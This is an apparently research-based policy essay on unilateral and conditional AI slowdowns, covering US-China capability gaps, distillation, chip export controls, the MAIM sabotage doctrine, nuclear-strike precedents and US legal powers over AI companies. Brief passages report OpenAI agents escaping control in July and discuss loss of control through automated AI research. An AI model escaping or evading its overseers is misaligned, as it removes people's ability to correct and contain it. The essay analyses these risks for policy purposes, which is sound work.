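The researchers who drafted MIRI's treaty put the US lead over China at about six months in November 2025, and Finke (2026) puts it at about seven. Brookings, another US think tank, says "several months or more". Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. It has found an average lag of four months since January 2026, roughly the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5. Chinese companies favour open weights and the leading US companies do not, so this lag is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for the gap between the countries.

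Most such estimates are backward-looking. As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, a backward-looking gap is the time since the leader had the ability that the follower has now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position, which is what limits a solo pause. If Chinese companies covered the remaining distance at half the speed US companies did, a backward gap of six months would be a forward gap of twelve. The forward gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research. Either gap can also change suddenly, because companies launch models at intervals of weeks or months.

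Comparisons of test scores make the US lead over China look negligible. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called it a record low. The two figures presumably come from different measures, since this record low is higher than the March figure.

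SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study of 447 models, found a gap of 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method. It also found that the scores developers reported for their own models were about five percentage points too high on average, an error about as large as the gap itself. US and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in how much they overstated their scores.

Converting a percentage gap in test scores into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. If the best models already answer nearly every question on a test, a small difference in score may represent a long period of development. Public tests also exclude models that companies keep to themselves, so the US lead may be longer than it looks. A government planning a solo pause should probably assume that it has four to seven months, and that this estimate could be off by several months in either direction.

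### How far Chinese progress depends on US models

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, point out that the current gap matters less than what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The derived ones come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning employees and the use of US models as research tools.

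There is decent evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. Tokenfeed reports that in February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. White House officials made similar accusations after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges is not a measure of how much the resulting models improved.

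The difference in hardware is indirect evidence that Chinese labs depend on the US. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic paper cites an analysis that puts the total computing capacity of the Chinese company Huawei at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With so little domestic hardware, Chinese models are surprisingly close behind US ones. Anthropic attributes this to distillation, smuggled chips and access to US chips in foreign data centres. Clever engineering could also be part of the explanation. *America First*, a blog post arguing for a US-only slowdown, acknowledges that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques now central to US models.

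If Chinese progress follows US progress, slowing US models alone might slow both without a treaty. *America First* presents this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability derives from public US models. The dependence is real, but its size is unknown without that measurement.

A US slowdown would also remove only part of the help Chinese developers get from the US. Distilling US models would stop helping them once they caught up, but smuggled chips would keep working, and Chinese researchers could still use existing US models to write code.

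### Holding back releases or holding back research

A company can delay the release of a model without slowing its own research. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, but withheld it from the public. It gave access to about 40 organisations, and in June to about 150, according to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from a centre at Fudan University in China. Delays like this limit misuse and give competitors less to copy, while the company keeps its lead.

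Withholding models from release does much less about loss of control. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July were running on unreleased models. IFP also warns that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate power in the company that has them. A withheld model isn't necessarily secure, either. Leahy and Alfour write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a position paper from the campaign group ControlAI, that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos.

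Slowing internal progress addresses the danger more directly. In November, Anthropic committed to an experimental 14-day wait between developing a new model and using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring such a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland and his colleagues modelled how much such measures would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

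| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The figures are medians of wide distributions. Those for the longer wait assume that companies apply it to every small improvement in an AI model. In the same forecasting model, postponing a single pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

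A 14-day wait would therefore use little of the US lead, but it would also provide little extra time. Even the 60- to 90-day wait would probably fit within the lead, but barely.

### Leading by example

A company that acts first may also change what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. He adds that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

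In a recent example, Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, advocated similar steps across the industry. But admitting inspectors is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up months of progress, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a slowdown.

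Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capability leads its rivals to compete on both. He argues that if the company's safety standards are still inadequate, the gains in safety don't justify the race in capability, especially since a company in second place can also set an example.

Beijing may be harder to influence. After Amodei's September essay, the state-backed Global Times called his plan to slow AI a "Cold War playbook" directed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026). But the plan also included continued export controls on chips, so the reaction doesn't show how China would respond to a slowdown without them.

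### The case against stopping alone

On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the same objection. Amodei partly agrees. On December 6 he wrote that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (AsiaOne, 2026). He thought the chances of China joining were "very low", but that its participation was worth pursuing. A week earlier he had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

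Leahy and Alfour describe a US ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament". AI is already useful in war, science and business, so a country that stopped building data centres would lose much more than its place in the race to superintelligence. They don't believe rivals would stop too. IFP sees a longer US lead as a source of leverage as well as time, which implies that a country that lets its lead shrink has less to bargain with.

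Taken literally, Bessent's statement is wrong, because two US companies had paused only weeks earlier. His point is presumably that a solo pause would do more harm than good. That conclusion depends on several premises:

- **The followers keep going at close to their old speed.** This is plausible while they are catching up, and less so afterwards if they rely heavily on distillation.
- **The halt outlasts the lead.** A country that is five months ahead and pauses for two is still ahead when it resumes. A single company has less room, because its nearest rival may be another US company only weeks behind.
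- **The new leader would be more dangerous than the old one.** Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments would misuse it. This is a serious argument about the use of AI, but it says less about loss of control. The July escape happened at a US company, and the Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a rogue AI, which could threaten its rule. That doesn't establish that Chinese companies are careful.
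- **The time gained achieves little.** If six months of alignment research greatly reduced the risk, losing the lead might be an acceptable price. Amodei and Lifland both think that more time would help, but disagree about how much is enough.
- **The halt makes an agreement no more likely.** Lifland thinks that an immediate pause would signal seriousness to China. Around the start of September, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV insisted that the United States first prove that any rules bind its own companies. Some visible restraint may therefore help to start negotiations, even if it gives up leverage.

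The objection is strong against a long national halt if the followers can advance on their own, but weak against a pause of a few weeks. It also leaves out the danger of continuing development. As in the two-country game, a government that thinks its own companies are likely to cause the catastrophe may have reason to stop them whatever its rival does.

### Commitments that depend on others

Companies, like countries, can make conditional commitments. Anthropic came close to making one in *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and the company worried that AI might soon develop its own successors without human involvement.

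Anthropic also said that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to check on the others. They would have to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. A pause by one lab "accomplishes much less", in Anthropic's view, because it changes which lab leads without starting a wider public deliberation.

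Anthropic used the word "expect", which is weaker than "promise", and named no companies, capability level or date. The verification it asked for did not exist, so nothing obliged it to act. The Fudan University analysis points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days earlier, and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days later. The releases didn't break the commitment, since nobody had met its condition. But a company can win a reputation for caution by making a commitment with a condition it doubts anyone will meet, so some suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic's later steps, such as the waiting period, are better evidence of its intentions because they did not depend on rivals.

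The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28 drew support from more companies. Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They made no commitments themselves and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

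The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). An early count found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, judging by LinkedIn profiles. But they included OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it understated the danger, objecting that phrases such as "emerging risks" could equally mean today's security incidents or human extinction. The vague wording probably helped attract signatures, but the signatories may therefore disagree about when to slow down.

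IFP tries to fill this gap with if-then rules. A government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and chips from that research into safety work or practical applications. IFP also says policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, a principle that would rule out many forms of unilateral restraint.

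Leahy and Alfour want international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to take a "leap of faith". They also doubt that a domestic ban on new data centres would prevent superintelligence, because companies could build abroad, use existing data centres, or improve their algorithms. They note that training a model equivalent to OpenAI's early GPT-2 once cost around $43,000 and now costs about $73.

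Yet they support banning superintelligence without waiting for other countries. In their view, a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it, so that country loses nothing by giving it up. Data centres and today's models, by contrast, have many valuable uses. The distinction is persuasive if superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But a legislature would still have to decide how close to superintelligence its companies may get, and the country would remain exposed to a superintelligence built elsewhere.

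A company can commit to slowing down on the condition that its rivals do too, but if every company waits for the others, none will slow down. No company can tell whether the condition has been met until there is a way to verify it. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

Under Anthropic's condition, development continues until others agree to stop. Lifland instead wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, US companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Pausing first avoids the problem of everyone waiting for others to stop, but the talks would have to succeed or fail before the US lead ran out.

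## Denying or destroying a rival's AI capacity

A government that doubts its rivals will slow down can try to slow them itself. The mildest way is to refuse to sell them chips, as the United States has done to China since October 2022. Sabotage and military strikes are far more severe. No government is known to have used either to stop another country from building frontier AI, so the evidence on them comes mostly from attacks on nuclear programmes.

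### How chip export controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. It scores a chip's processing performance, which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The seller needs a licence for chips above certain limits, and BIS has usually presumed that it will refuse one for China. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they bind TSMC.

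BIS can act quickly because it doesn't need a vote in Congress. It issued its latest rule under a 2018 law, without first asking for public comment, and announced it on November 16, 2026. Companies with sales under way got 90 days to obtain the new licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

A government can loosen the controls just as quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to most countries, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would drop the caps. In January 2026 BIS ended the presumption of refusal for some chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H200, and now weighs each application. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. Among other things, the seller must certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers (Federal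 Register, 2026). The presumption still applies to Chinese companies' sites in most other countries, so a Chinese company might find it easier to get a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

### Smuggling and rented computing

Smugglers have brought banned chips into China, and Chinese companies have also rented them abroad. A developer in Beijing can train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that Chinese-owned companies in any country need licences for advanced chips, but a company that rents computing time from someone else isn't importing a chip.

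The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Diplomacy can therefore affect how strictly officials enforce export controls, even though the controls need no foreign government's consent.

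The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power. Data centres and chip exporters must check whether anyone in China, or in more than 20 other countries under US arms embargoes, directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because the risk of diversion is higher. BIS announced the rule three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and US officials were preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). It is too early to say how well the rule works, but much depends on whether data centre operators are able and willing to identify the owners behind shell companies.

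### What the controls have delayed

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, but a rough calculation suggests that the controls achieve less than the hardware figures imply. The analysis cited earlier puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. If the compute behind leading models quadruples every year, developers with 4% of the hardware would be about 2.3 years behind. Yet the estimated US lead is only four to seven months. Smuggling, distillation and the other help described earlier must make up most of the difference, unless hardware matters less than most people think. The controls may still account for much of the remaining lead.

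China can also adapt. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model developed with much less infrastructure than its US rivals used. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that the model surprised senior officials in two US administrations. A shortage of chips gives engineers a reason to use them more efficiently and Beijing a reason to build up its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to offer chips in return for safety commitments. China can retaliate too. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare-earth minerals, which it suspended after talks with Trump.

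If the controls turn out to be unnecessary, the damage is limited. Nvidia loses sales, and relations with China suffer. A government can lift the controls, but it can't undo the growth they encouraged in a Chinese industry.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Export controls can lengthen a lead, but they don't stop a rival that already has enough chips. Sabotage is a harsher way to restrain one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance or lose control of a system that threatened everyone. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to pursue such a project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured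 destruction.

An effort to deny or destroy a rival's AI capacity would begin with spying, as each country watched the other's chips, data centres and researchers for signs of a bid for dominance. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the clearest sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human involvement. A country that detected this would start with limited sabotage and escalate only if the project continued.

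| Step | What the attacker needs | How the target can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of a training run | Access to the developer's systems without discovery | Restart from an earlier copy of the model and improve security |
| Open cyberattack on data centres | The ability to disable equipment at many sites | Isolate the equipment, or attack in return |
| Missile strikes on data centres | Weapons that can reach the sites, and a willingness to risk war | Shoot back, or move the work to dispersed or buried sites |
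| Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | A willingness to fight a wider war | Fight a wider war |

The proposal also includes steps to make this less dangerous. Governments would discuss their red lines, build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening AI projects against attack. Later they could add inspections.

A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, but MAIM relies on attacking a project before it has harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reply to several critics that MAIM therefore doesn't require a force that can survive a first strike, or certainty about who carried out an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees the same difference as a serious flaw. In his view, the Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither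 could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

### Whether anyone could see the red line

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A country could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and no government treated any step toward that as grounds for sabotage, which is some evidence for this view.

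Foreign governments would also have to judge a model's abilities without access to it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that even developers have trouble predicting these abilities, which can grow considerably after pre-training. Spies and satellites can detect chips and data centres, but they may not detect a better algorithm. A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake a large commercial project for one.

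False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that in any given quarter there is a 2% chance that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion. Suppose also that an intelligence agency detects a real one 90% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of the quarters when there is none. Only about 27% of its alarms would then be correct. A government might reasonably investigate on that basis, but launching missiles would be reckless.

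Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines needn't be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested the limit. They also say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be long enough to confirm a warning and act. A state could also use limited sabotage to signal to a rival that it had gone too far.

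Ambiguous threats sometimes deter, but the target has to guess what would provoke an attack, and here the attacker also has to guess what the target is doing. Inspections would reduce the attacker's guesswork, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, since a state would need to know what its rival was doing before it could make a credible threat.

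### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Frontier AI is vulnerable to attack today. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that most AI companies have weak security, and that a powerful state could block the supply chain for months or years.

An attack can damage a project without stopping it. Developers monitor training runs closely and can return to an earlier copy of a model if something goes wrong. In the exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI concedes that the sample is small. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

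The threat of delay may not deter a state much, either. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses its project whether it obeys or is sabotaged, so it ends up about equally badly off. On that reasoning, it might as well try. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten something worse than losing the project. MIRI argues that this would move MAIM away from fairly stable "deterrence by denial", which makes an action likely to fail, and towards "deterrence by punishment", which is more likely to escalate.

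Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even when it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. If it continued anyway, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it claims less than the original argument that the threat of sabotage would deter both sides.

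MAIM also conflicts with good security. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists policies that would suit someone who wanted MAIM to work. One is to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into AI projects and disrupt them without missiles. But a foreign government that can sabotage a company can also steal from it, and perhaps terrorists could too. Better security would prevent theft, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone.

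### The risk of retaliation

An attacker would have to expect the target to absorb the damage without escalating much. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could count on this, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review indicated that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might provoke a nuclear response. Missile strikes on American soil would be even more dangerous.

For a case in which the United States leads, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack in ways that delayed US development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are personal judgements, and the steps are less independent than the multiplication assumes because,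 as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Mutual fear could also cause a war neither side wanted. If each government believes the other will strike as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, each has a reason to strike first.

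Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are partly right, because frightened governments may well resort to sabotage without adopting MAIM as a policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* also describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome. That makes it sensible to prepare for such a crisis, but it doesn't show that governments should leave their companies open to attack.

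Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would disperse and protect its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These plans reduce the temptation to strike first but do little to slow AI development, and protecting a data centre does not reduce the risk of losing control of the AI inside it.

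MIRI would keep the threat but move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier for other countries to see than automated research is. This would mean giving up some useful AI long before anyone could prove that it was dangerous.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a red line of this kind in *Time* magazine in 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters, cap the compute anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. Countries would immediately agree to keep the work from moving elsewhere, and would track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI quotes him.

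He also wrote that nuclear powers in the agreement should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers concluded that he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He later said he had not suggested this. He had proposed enforcing the limit with conventional strikes, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Using force to enforce an agreement differs from a unilateral strike, even with the same weapons and target, because the members would publish the limit beforehand and obey it themselves. A country could therefore avoid attack by accepting the same restriction as everyone else. A state that bombed its rival's data centres while running its own would appear to want superintelligence for itself. Under an agreement, several governments could also examine the evidence before acting, which would offer some protection against the unilateralist's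 curse.

These advantages are weakest against a country that never joined, which is the case Yudkowsky described. In general, a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't consented to it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which the United States and China can each veto. The treaty's members could argue that a dangerous data centre threatens them as directly as an attack does, but that would stretch the usual meaning of self-defence. A nuclear-armed country could also retaliate, no matter how many governments had approved the strike.

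### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that could have supplied material for a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources to dispute the long-held view that the strike was a success. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without having firmly decided to do so. The attack led it to begin a secret weapons programme with far more resources. Iraq had to use a slower and more difficult method, but within ten years it was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

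Israel's 2007 strike on a secret Syrian reactor turned out better for the attacker. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. MIRI says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its production of enriched uranium kept growing. Jon Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the worm caused a modest delay at most. The best argument for beginning with covert sabotage is that Stuxnet caused this delay without starting a war.

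In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared the wider record of attacks on nuclear facilities. They found that some had delayed the target's programme, but doubted that attackers could repeat those successes against a country like Iran. In an earlier study of cases from 1941 to 2000, they found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country's nuclear programme when they had fought that country before, when it was highly autocratic, and when its foreign policy conflicted with their own.

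Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in with strikes on three of them. The bombing damaged important equipment. An early US intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was up to two years. The bombing also made the rest of the programme harder to monitor, because Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, so they evidently didn't think the first strikes had been enough.

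### How far the comparison holds

A delay of a few months would matter more in AI than it did in these nuclear cases. The US lead over China is so short that a strike that set the US back a year could put China ahead. Rebuilding might also take longer. Iran could make its own centrifuges, but nearly every country needs TSMC's chips, and an attacker that also controlled the supply could keep a damaged programme short of hardware for years. But an AI model is harder to destroy than a reactor, because a developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and run them on any suitable chips that survive.

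Iraq's experience may be the most relevant to China. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, sabotage could provoke the all-out Chinese programme it was meant to prevent, as the Osirak strike provoked an all-out nuclear programme in Iraq. Even export controls carry some of this risk, though China can respond to them without going to war.

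The greatest difference is that the countries whose nuclear programmes were bombed had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them. Before China's first nuclear test in 1964, American officials considered attacking its nuclear facilities but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

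## Executive orders, emergency powers and lawsuits

A government can stop its own companies far more safely than it can stop a rival country's. In the United States, the president and his officials have broad powers over domestic companies and can use some of them within days. But no federal law explicitly lets them halt an AI training run, so they would have to adapt powers that Congress granted for wars, foreign threats and government purchasing.

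An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has legal force only if the Constitution or a statute supports it, so it doesn't add to these powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back.

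| Power | Who decides | Finding needed | Could it halt a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president or an official acting for him | The order is necessary or appropriate to promote national defence | Perhaps indirectly, by taking over the chips |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president | There is an emergency caused by an unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Probably only if a foreign country or person has an interest in the run |
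| Supply-chain exclusion | The head of an agency | National security requires it, and milder steps are not reasonably available | No, it only takes away customers |
| Informal request | Any official | None | Only if the company agrees |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. Its strongest powers are in Title I. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides them into two groups. The president can put government orders ahead of a company's other work, which officials do routinely. He can also make companies accept contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since.

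*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes how Congress widened the definition of "national defence" from military and atomic energy programmes to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A president who believed that a model could disable the power grid could easily link the model to national defence.

Turning a law about production into a ban would be harder. Title I contains no general power to forbid work, so the most plausible workaround is to take over the hardware. Officials could order a developer to use 100,000 chips for urgent government work, such as finding security flaws, which would stop any training run on those chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost the government about $144 million a month. But the developer might move the run to other chips, and a judge might well see the order as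 a pretext.

To allocate chips across the whole market, the president would also have to find that they were scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government couldn't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. AI chips may be scarce enough, but the government would struggle to argue that it needed them if its aim was to keep them idle.

Title VII of the DPA lets the government demand information. President Joe Biden used it in October 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Mehra argues that even this went too far, because the reports had little to do with increasing supplies and the dangers were partly speculative. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order makes it harder to claim the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, but he calls the use of Title I an enormous escalation. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers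 from ambiguous laws. An order to stop training would probably be harder to defend than anything either president has tried under the DPA.

Title VII also allows companies to make voluntary agreements that competition law would normally forbid. These agreements may be more useful than compulsion for pacing AI development. But they exist to prepare industry for defence emergencies, and using one to slow an industry down would be new.

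The powers are also temporary. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the DPA was due to expire that September, so any later order would depend on another extension. Congress let it lapse in September 1990, and it was not in force during the Gulf War.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Trump administration has threatened to use Title I to make an AI company loosen its limits on the use of its models. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24, he told Amodei that he would invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

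Rozenshtein explains that the legal answer depended on what Hegseth was demanding. If Hegseth wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. It is unclear whether the law lets the government make a company supply something it doesn't normally sell, although the broad wording of the allocation power somewhat favours the government.

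If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, his case would be weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its training decisions as speech. Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge refused the request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

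An order to stop training raises a different problem because the government would not be asking for a product, but companies could use some of the same defences. Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic would most likely have responded to a formal order by complying under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and immediately asking a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do this within days, so an order may not last long.

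After the negotiations failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that this restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work. But many federal agencies were still using Claude months later, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

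Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

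Hegseth's two positions are hard to reconcile. Rozenshtein points out that the DPA threat implied that Claude was essential to national defence, while the label implied that it was too risky to use. The Pentagon can still reasonably argue that elected governments should decide how their armed forces use a weapon or tool. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should make the rules for military AI.

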